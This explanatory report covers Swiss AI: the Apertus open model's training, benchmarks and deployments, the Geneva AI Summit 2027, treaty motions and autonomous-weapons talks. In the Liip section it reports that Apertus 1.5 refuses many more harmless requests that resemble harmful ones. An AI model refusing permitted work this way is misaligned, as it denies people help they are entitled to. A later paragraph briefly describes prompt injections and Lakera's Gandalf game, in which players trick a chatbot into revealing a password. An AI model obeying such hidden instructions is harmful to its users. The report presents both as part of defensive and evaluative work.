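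The team gave the charter to Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a Chinese model, and had it rate candidate answers from 1 to 9 by how well they fitted Swiss values. Training then made the higher-rated answers more likely. The team tested the ratings on answers that Qwen itself had made worse step by step. This test shows that the model can identify bad answers, but is weak evidence that its ratings reflect a Swiss understanding of neutrality.

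The developers also surveyed 163 Swiss residents. Among those with an opinion, agreement with the articles averaged 97.3%. But few people would oppose clear answers or preventing harm, and the survey did not ask whether Apertus follows the articles.

### Training compute and the EU threshold

Training a model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵, above which a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk. The act can apply to Swiss developers. Providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents, and they lose the act's exemptions for open models.

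Apertus 1.0 reached 63% of that threshold. The 2 trillion tokens added for version 1.5 bring the total to about 7.1 × 10²⁴, or 71%. A 70-billion-parameter model would reach the threshold at around 24 trillion tokens, so a somewhat larger successor could easily cross it. However, the threshold measures training compute, and Apertus shows how loosely compute and ability can be related.

### A weak start

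Version 1.0 did well for a fully open model but poorly against open-weight ones. On INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge in 44 languages, the larger Apertus model scored 58.2%, the best result among the fully open models that Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared. Meta's Llama 3.3, which is the same size and nine months older, scored 71.9%. In mathematics, Apertus scored 30.8% and Llama 60.3%. Llama scored higher even on SwitzerlandQA, the Apertus team's own test of Swiss knowledge, with 74.3% to Apertus's 67.2%.

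Swissinfo's *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* reports that some users were calling Apertus "unusable" within weeks of its launch. Federico Magnolfi of Artificialy, a Ticino company that builds products on Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

The restrictions on data explain part of this. In a trial with the small model, Hernández-Cano and colleagues found that excluding instruction data with unsuitable licences cut the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, from 54% to 39%. But OLMo 2, a fully open American model with fewer than half as many parameters, beat the larger Apertus on MMLU by 77.9% to 69.6%, so openness can't be the whole explanation. The team had not yet used the reinforcement learning that helped many rivals in mathematics and programming. It probably also set the larger model's learning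 rate, the size of each adjustment to the weights, too low. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the technical report on the next version, reports better results in trials after doubling the rate.

### Version 1.5

The team released Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 after training the existing models further, the small one on 4 trillion more tokens and the large one on 2 trillion. The team had planned 4 trillion for the large model too, but halved that to free computing time for its next project.

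The new version accepts images and sound as well as text, but still produces only text. A separate program turns images and sound into tokens. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes 1,024 tokens, and a minute of audio becomes 2,400. Apertus can now take in 262,144 tokens at once, four times as many as before. In an optional thinking mode, it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. According to the Swiss AI Initiative's model card, *Apertus v1.5 8B*, the model can't call external tools in this mode. That limits its use as an agent, a system that carries out a task in several steps.

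The results below, in percent and without thinking mode, come from Xu and colleagues. Gemma 4 is an open-weight model from Google.

| Test | Apertus 1.0 70B | Apertus 1.5 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B (fully open) | Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 70.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 65.1 | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 34.4 | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 |
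| Programming (HumanEval) | 46.6 | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 |
| Knowledge in many languages (Global-MMLU) | 62.9 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 84.7 |
| Swiss knowledge (SwitzerlandQA) | 67.3 | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 |

Apertus improved on every measure, most of all in mathematics, programming and following instructions. It still trails a Google model less than half its size on all of them, including Swiss knowledge. Thinking mode raises its mathematics score to 73.6%, compared with 88.2% for OLMo's thinking version. The small Apertus compares better with its peers, and it beat every model of its class in the comparison at following instructions, including open-weight ones. The report does not compare either size with the leading commercial models.

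Romansh, Switzerland's fourth national language, has about 60,000 speakers and little text online. For Apertus 1.0, the developers assembled about 46,000 training examples in its six written varieties. Persoenlich.com's *Lia Rumantscha: Apertus übersetzt jetzt besser ins Romanische* (2026) reports that bilingual raters later scored translations from German into Sursilvan, one of these varieties, at 51.8 out of 100 for version 1.0 and 77.1 for version 1.5. Lia Rumantscha, the umbrella organisation for the language, attributes the improvement to training material from its work with the University of Zurich. For a small language, good texts from a partner may help more than a large amount of additional web text.

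### Apertus against GPT-5.6 Luna in Zurich

The most practical test so far comes from Liip, a Zurich digital agency that runs a chatbot for questions about the city. The chatbot's main version uses GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and cheapest model in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and a parallel version uses Apertus. Both search the city's official web pages and write an answer from what they find. In August 2026 Liip (2026) put the same 20 questions to both versions and had its software score the answers from 1 to 6. Apertus 1.5 averaged 4.70, up from 4.40 for version 1.0, and Luna averaged 5.15. Luna scored higher on six questions and Apertus on two, and they tied on the other twelve.

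Five of the 20 questions were about the chatbot itself, such as whether it speaks French. Luna got its only score of 1 when someone asked in German who it was. On the other 15 questions, Apertus averages 4.53 and Luna 5.40, nearly double the gap across all 20. Luna also does better in the records of real users, where Liip's software rated 87% of its answers as good, compared with 59% for Apertus 1.5 and 40% for version 1.0. On faithfulness, which measures how well an answer sticks to the city's documents, Apertus scored 0.56 and Luna 0.84.

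Not all of this is due to Apertus, because its version of the chatbot used different search software and received only half as much text per question. When someone asked in English who the mayor was, Apertus replied that the documents didn't give the name, and Liip suspects the search was the cause. Version 1.0 had answered with the previous mayor's name. The new version declines more often when it lacks information, which is better than giving a wrong name. But Xu and colleagues found that it also refuses many more harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

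Liip limited the text because each token cost about four times as much with Apertus as with Luna. The agency has not used Apertus in client projects so far.

### Infrastructure or a model too weak to compete?

After a year, Apertus had passed four million downloads on the platform Hugging Face. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one developer can download a model many times and never deploy it. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the project's user community, told Swissinfo that Apertus had at least 70 external deployments and more than a hundred derived models. Public AI offers a free public chat with the model (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*).

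The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate administrative documents, and its migration office, which handles personal papers in many languages, benefits most. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how journalists at the Basel news site Bajour use Apertus to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts for politicians who have changed their position. EPFL researchers have used Apertus as one basis for MeditronFO, a framework for medical language models, and Singapore's SEA-LION project has adapted the model to Southeast Asian languages.

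Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, says that Apertus is meant to be a trustworthy foundation for others, not a competitor to the best commercial models. The case for it is strongest in translation. On Swiss government texts, even the small Apertus scored within 0.6 points of Gemma 4 31B on an automatic quality measure in all twelve directions between English, German, French and Italian. Researchers can also trace what the model learned back to its data, which neither Google nor OpenAI allows. And the project gives Swiss engineers experience in training a large model from scratch, which they couldn't get by renting one.

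Data protection is a weaker reason to choose Apertus than it seems, because Ticino can keep its documents on its own computers with any open-weight model, including Gemma or Qwen. Only a fully open model such as Apertus lets users check what went into the training, but many offices may not value that enough to accept worse answers.

Critics can also object that Apertus takes a significant share of Switzerland's public computing resources, which other scientists could use for climate models or drug research. Lavrovsky acknowledges a debate about how to allocate them. The team's own figures show that Apertus is too weak to compete as a general assistant. It has a good case as a research project and a translation tool, which would be stronger if the team published what each version cost. The next test is Apertus 2.0, planned for 2027.

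### Institutes, foreign laboratories and security firms

Swiss AI research is much older than Apertus. IDSIA, an institute in Lugano founded in 1988, became known for its work on neural networks that can retain information over long sequences, which were later used for speech recognition and translation on millions of phones. Idiap in Martigny has specialised in speech, biometrics and human-machine interaction since 1991. ETH Zurich and EPFL each have an AI centre that connects researchers across departments, and the two centres jointly run the Swiss National AI Institute.

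Google, the largest private AI employer in Switzerland, has been in Zurich since 2004 and employs several thousand people there, some of whom work on its Gemini models. Anthropic opened a Zurich office in 2024, and OpenAI announced one that December. OpenAI staffed its office with three researchers from Google DeepMind, but Meta hired them away about six months later. These companies came partly to hire ETH graduates, and they pay far more than a university can. Some engineers who learn their trade on Apertus will therefore end up working for its competitors, although many may stay in Zurich.

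Swiss start-ups have done better in testing and protecting AI than in building large models. LatticeFlow, a spin-off from ETH Zurich, published COMPL-AI with the university and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT in October 2024. It turns the general requirements of the EU AI Act into technical tests that anyone can run on a language model. The first round covered 12 models and found weaknesses in robustness, safety and fairness. A good score doesn't prove that a company complies with the act, because many of the act's duties concern documentation and human oversight, which no test of a model can measure.

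Lakera, founded in Zurich in 2021, makes software that checks a language model's inputs and outputs. The software mainly looks for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text or web page that make a chatbot ignore its rules. The company collected many examples of such attacks through Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. Lakera now belongs to the Israeli security company Check Point, which announced the purchase in September 2025.

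## What does Switzerland want from AI diplomacy in Geneva, and who is pressing it to go further?

Apertus gives Switzerland little say in how the leading companies develop AI, but its role as host in Geneva gives it more. The city is home to the UN's European headquarters, the ITU and dozens of other international organisations, so many of the diplomats who deal with technology already work there. The government wants to use the Geneva AI Summit in June 2027 to attract investment and keep digital diplomacy in the city. Some members of parliament also want the government to use the summit to start work on a binding treaty on the most severe risks of AI.

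### What Geneva's AI forums can decide

None of Geneva's regular AI forums can impose rules on states. The oldest is AI for Good, which the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, has run since 2017. It combines a trade fair with a conference, and its practical results come mostly through the ITU's work on technical standards. In 2018, for instance, the ITU and the World Health Organization set up a group on AI for health, which spent five years working on methods for testing medical AI. Manufacturers can ignore such guidance unless a government or a buyer insists on it.

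In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, in the same week as AI for Good. It brought together several thousand people from more than 170 countries, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The General Assembly created the Dialogue in 2025, along with a panel of 40 experts who summarise the evidence on AI each year. Governments use the Dialogue to compare policies, and its co-chairs sum up the discussion. The Dialogue cannot adopt a treaty or supervise a company, and its mandate excludes military AI. The General Assembly chose New York for the second meeting, in 2027.

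Switzerland has also helped set up two smaller bodies. The Geneva Science and Diplomacy Anticipator (GESDA), a foundation created in 2019 by the Swiss and Geneva authorities, asks scientists what their fields might achieve in 5, 10 and 25 years and publishes their answers for diplomats in its *Science Breakthrough Radar*. Forecasts over 25 years are mostly informed guesses, and no government has to act on them. GESDA's most tangible result is the Open Quantum Institute, which is now at the physics laboratory CERN and helps researchers from countries without quantum computers get access to them.

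The International Computation and AI Network (ICAIN), launched in Davos in January 2024, is meant to share computing power and expertise with researchers in poorer countries. In Digital Watch's *Welcome address*, a Swiss speaker describes its purpose as making AI research and solutions accessible worldwide. The founding partners include the Swiss foreign ministry, ETH Zurich, EPFL, the research network Data Science Africa and the Finnish centre that runs the LUMI supercomputer. ICAIN has no regulatory power. It could give a university in Nairobi computing time it could never afford, but only as much as ICAIN's members are willing to divert from their own scientists.

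Having all this in one city is useful to Switzerland because each meeting attracts others. During the same week in July 2026, the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the world organisation of parliaments, offered lawmakers their own sessions, according to its *Geneva AI Governance Week* (2026).

### How Switzerland won the summit

The government's reasons for wanting the summit appear in *Austragung eines KI-Gipfels in der Schweiz*, a set of documents from UVEK (Rösti's ministry, which covers environment, transport, energy and communications) and EDA (the foreign ministry). The set, released under freedom of information law, includes two draft papers for the Federal Council, from June and December 2025.

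The ministries wanted to present Switzerland as a strong location for AI and encourage small and medium-sized Swiss companies to use it. They also hoped Switzerland could help bring rival powers together, since a small exporting country depends on international rules. Finally, they wanted to discuss human dignity and unequal access to AI in the home of the Geneva Conventions.

The ministries wrote that UN headquarters was trying to move important parts of digital policy, including AI governance, from Geneva to New York. They added that Gulf states and some European countries were trying to attract international organisations to their own cities, and that the new US administration's policies were shrinking Geneva's institutions. A summit would give governments a reason to keep coming to Geneva.

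There is no formal procedure for choosing the host, but each host has a say in who hosts next, so Switzerland had to persuade India. Rösti had expressed interest at the Bletchley Park and Paris summits, and Swiss officials had been in close contact with the Indian organisers since December 2024. Switzerland co-chaired a working group for the New Delhi summit and planned a joint event with India at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The December budget included CHF 130,000 for the bid, of which CHF 50,000 was for an exhibition stand in New Delhi. Other countries also wanted to host the summit, and in December India had still made no official promise.

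On 28 January 2026, the Federal Council confirmed its offer to host the AI summit (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). In New Delhi on 19 February, President Guy Parmelin announced that Geneva would be the next host.

### Ministers, money and sponsors

The June 2025 draft proposed a summit of ministers. Geneva can handle ministerial conferences without special arrangements, while hosting heads of state and government would have cost several million francs more for security, protocol and support. UVEK and EDA acknowledged that leaders attract more attention, and that the Bletchley Park and Paris summits had received far more than the ministerial summit in Seoul. They thought Switzerland would lose less by inviting only ministers than a large country with a powerful president would, since it has no such figure.

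The budget was about CHF 5 million, compared with about 43 million for Britain's summit and 11 million for France's. These figures are not fully comparable. The June draft had put the French cost at €13 million without security, and the Swiss figure excludes protection for heads of state and salaries for the federal staff who prepare the summit. But much of the saving is real, because the ITU will hold AI for Good in Geneva the same week and can provide much of the surrounding programme.

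The detailed budget of December 2025 came to CHF 4.9 million, or almost 5.4 million with a reserve. It includes CHF 1 million for renting and servicing the Palexpo exhibition centre, CHF 575,000 for communication, and CHF 375,000 for lunches and coffee breaks for around 2,200 people. About five working groups, which are supposed to prepare results such as declarations or agreements, get CHF 85,000 for their meetings before the summit. The budget is mainly for running a conference and includes little for a long negotiation, though it excludes diplomats' salaries, which are the main cost of negotiating.

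In August 2026 the Federal Council chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and set two priorities, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026): AI as a driver of prosperity for all, and its trustworthy, responsible and safe use. Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, became the government's delegate for the summit. She is to recruit high-level participants and encourage initiatives that outlast the event. The cost had risen to nearly CHF 6 million, as La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) also reported.

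The government has not announced a change from a ministerial-level summit, but it no longer stresses that level. The August release and BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) both call the summit "high-level" without saying who will represent each country. In New Delhi, Parmelin had said that Switzerland was ready to welcome "global leaders", according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). The cost has risen by only about CHF 0.6 million since December, less than the ministries estimated a summit of presidents would add. But the August figure covers only the main event, and extra security could be paid for from another budget.

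Outside money was a condition from the start. The Federal Council ruled out additional federal funds, so UVEK offered CHF 2 million from its existing budget and the EDA offered staff and services worth CHF 1.4 million. That left a gap of about CHF 2 million. By December 2025 the ministries had pledges of CHF 2.5 million from cantons, companies, foundations, universities and others, CHF 750,000 of it only verbal. The contributions and pledges total CHF 5.9 million, almost exactly the cost announced in August.

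The Federal Council says that sponsors will not influence the summit's direction, official agenda or political outcomes. But the sponsorship terms in the released papers offered anyone who paid at least CHF 250,000 a place on a panel in the official programme, six admissions to the invitation-only core summit and two seats at a VIP dinner. A place on a panel doesn't let a company write a declaration, but it does give the company a hearing that a critic who hasn't paid could get only by invitation.

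### "Minimal" rules or a treaty?

Rösti set out the Swiss position in two statements in July 2026. At the Global Dialogue on 6 July, he spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition, which Switzerland chaired that year. He asked for AI governance firmly anchored in human rights, warned of arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and weakened institutions, and said the UN should set an example in its own use of AI. On 8 July he said that international governance of AI was a good thing if it was "minimal", as Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026) reported.

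In September he was more open about the commercial purpose. According to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026), he said the main goal was to show that Switzerland offers the best basis for investing in AI projects. He said innovation was mainly up to business and research, while the state was responsible for trust. He also acknowledged that one country alone cannot answer many of the open questions about regulating AI.

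Thomas Schneider, the Swiss ambassador who chaired the drafting of the AI Convention, argues in *From New Delhi to Geneva* that "many more binding and non-binding" instruments, often specific to a sector, will have to complement the convention. He has compared AI with engines, which are subject to thousands of technical, legal and unwritten norms, according to Digital Watch's *Building Trusted AI at Scale Cities Startups & Digital Sovereignty*. The two men may disagree less than it seems, because a government can want little from any single global regime and still accept many narrow rules, which is roughly how Switzerland regulates AI at home.

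Linda De Ventura, a Social Democratic member of the National Council, wants Switzerland to go further. In the autumn session of 2026, she and 14 co-signatories submitted a motion that would oblige the Federal Council to use the Geneva summit to start an international process towards a binding agreement on the severe risks of particularly powerful AI. The motion calls for the agreement to be as ambitious as possible, but does not require the summit itself to conclude a treaty.

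The Federal Council opposed the motion in November, although it partly shares the concern, according to Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026). Its general policy may explain why, since Rösti wants minimal international rules and the August plan calls for partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches. A host that announces a treaty as its goal might also lose the governments whose companies build the strongest models. The United States refused to sign even the non-binding declaration at the Paris summit. But a process can begin without every major power, and a host that waits for all of them may never start one.

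The motion also has little time. The National Council has to vote first, then the Council of States, and parliament has only three sessions before the summit, in December, March and June. If the Council of States adopted the motion in June, diplomats would have only days to act on it.

A second motion, submitted jointly by members of all parliamentary groups, asks for an ambitious summit and enough money to fund it. It has better prospects, as the Federal Council recommends accepting it. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member of the National Council and one of those behind the motion, describes the government in *Parldigi direkt* (Andrey, 2026) as hesitant at first and more ambitious since. Schurter (2026), in *Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung*, reported that National Council members from every group wanted global AI risks at the centre of the summit. The government is thus willing to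 promise an ambitious summit, but not to commit itself to a treaty process.

Andrey wants an international basis for dealing with extreme risks, as exists for nuclear energy, large banks and dangerous chemicals. He also wants independent testing, because developers now largely check their own models. He proposes that the National Test Institute for Cybersecurity do this testing, and that Geneva become for AI what Basel is for banking. The Basel comparison weakens the case for starting with a treaty, because the Basel Committee's banking standards have no legal force of their own and national supervisors turn them into binding rules. A similar body for AI could begin work sooner than a treaty could enter into force, but it would need supervisors with enough power and expertise to apply its standards, and few countries have such supervisors.

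Andrey also prefers "Innovation through Trust" to the official theme, because he sees trust as a condition of innovation. The government largely agrees. A Swiss speech at AI for Good, published by the federal environment office (BAFU), described responsible innovation and technological progress as reinforcing each other. Andrey and the government disagree mainly about who tests the models and whether anyone can stop a dangerous one.

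Some outside advisers take a middle position. The foundation ICT4Peace and the conference GenAI Zürich held an invitation-only roundtable on 1 April 2026, collected written comments and sent a report to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) recommends a platform that helps countries put trustworthy AI into practice, "not a universal treaty process" and not only a showcase for national prestige. Respondents wanted more participants from poorer countries and openness about who sets the agenda and who gets invited. A voluntary platform would be easier to achieve than a treaty, but it offers little protection against a developer that takes severe risks and stays away.

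### The groups that work on severe risks

PauseAI, an international campaign with a Swiss branch, goes furthest. It wants a treaty that halts the training of the most powerful AI systems until developers can build them safely and under democratic control. The De Ventura motion is milder because it leaves the content of an agreement open.

PauseAI judges the earlier summits by whether they brought such a treaty closer. It had set out to persuade one government to hold a safety summit, and it notes that Britain announced the Bletchley Park summit five weeks after the first PauseAI protest. That is weak evidence of influence, since many scientists and officials were pressing the British government at the time. Before the Paris summit, PauseAI complained that safety was only one of five tracks and that the organiser, Anne Bouverot, dismissed "alarmist discourse". The Geneva theme could disappoint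 the campaign in the same way, because safety is only part of one of its two priorities.

Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank that is also active in Brussels, works less publicly. It writes policy proposals for politicians and officials, and favours stronger safety requirements and outside evaluation for the most capable general-purpose models. In Zurich and Lausanne, student groups such as Zurich AI Safety and Safe AI Lausanne mainly run courses, discussions and research projects. They focus more on encouraging fellow students to work on the technical problems of controlling AI than on making demands of the government. Their effect would appear several years later in the students' careers, some of which will be at the foreign laboratories in Zurich.

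Members of parliament now make some of the same demands as these groups, but the overlap doesn't show who persuaded whom. AI also advanced quickly in 2026, and the summit gave politicians an occasion to make demands they might have made anyway.

### Autonomous weapons

The Global Dialogue excludes military AI, and the AI Convention does not cover national defence. The main talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action, are held in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Fondation pour Genève (2026) compares the task with the negotiations on nuclear and chemical weapons. It warns that a remote operator can no longer control everything when many machines are in use at once.

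Switzerland wants new international rules but not a ban on all autonomy in weapons. In 2016 it proposed starting from existing international humanitarian law, which requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. It now supports an approach with two tiers:

| | Examples | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | A weapon whose effects its users cannot predict or control well enough to comply with humanitarian law | No development or use |
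| Regulation | A system that shoots down incoming missiles around a ship | Use under limits on targets, area and duration, with sufficient human control |

This approach spares defensive systems that armies have used for decades, so more states can accept it. Its weakness is the boundary between the tiers, because a government can declare its own weapon predictable enough and outsiders will rarely see the software or test results. The second tier has a similar problem, since an operator with five seconds to approve each of forty targets has only nominal control.

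The talks proceed by consensus, so a single state can block a result. Russia has opposed new binding rules, and the United States and India have also resisted a treaty. At the review conference in December 2021, many states wanted to start negotiations, but the parties agreed only to keep talking. In 2023 they asked their expert group to formulate elements of a possible instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The deadline was the next review conference, in November 2026, where the parties needed consensus to open negotiations or renew the mandate. Without consensus, the mandate would lapse.

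Consensus has sometimes worked, as in 1995, when the parties banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them widely. But when they failed to agree on a ban on anti-personnel mines, Canada and other governments negotiated one outside the convention, and 122 states signed it in December 1997. The United States, Russia and China have never joined that treaty.

Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty have a similar alternative in the UN General Assembly, which decides by majority. In December 2024, 166 states, including Switzerland, voted for a resolution that led to consultations in New York in May 2025. This route has an added drawback for Switzerland because it would move another part of AI diplomacy out of Geneva.
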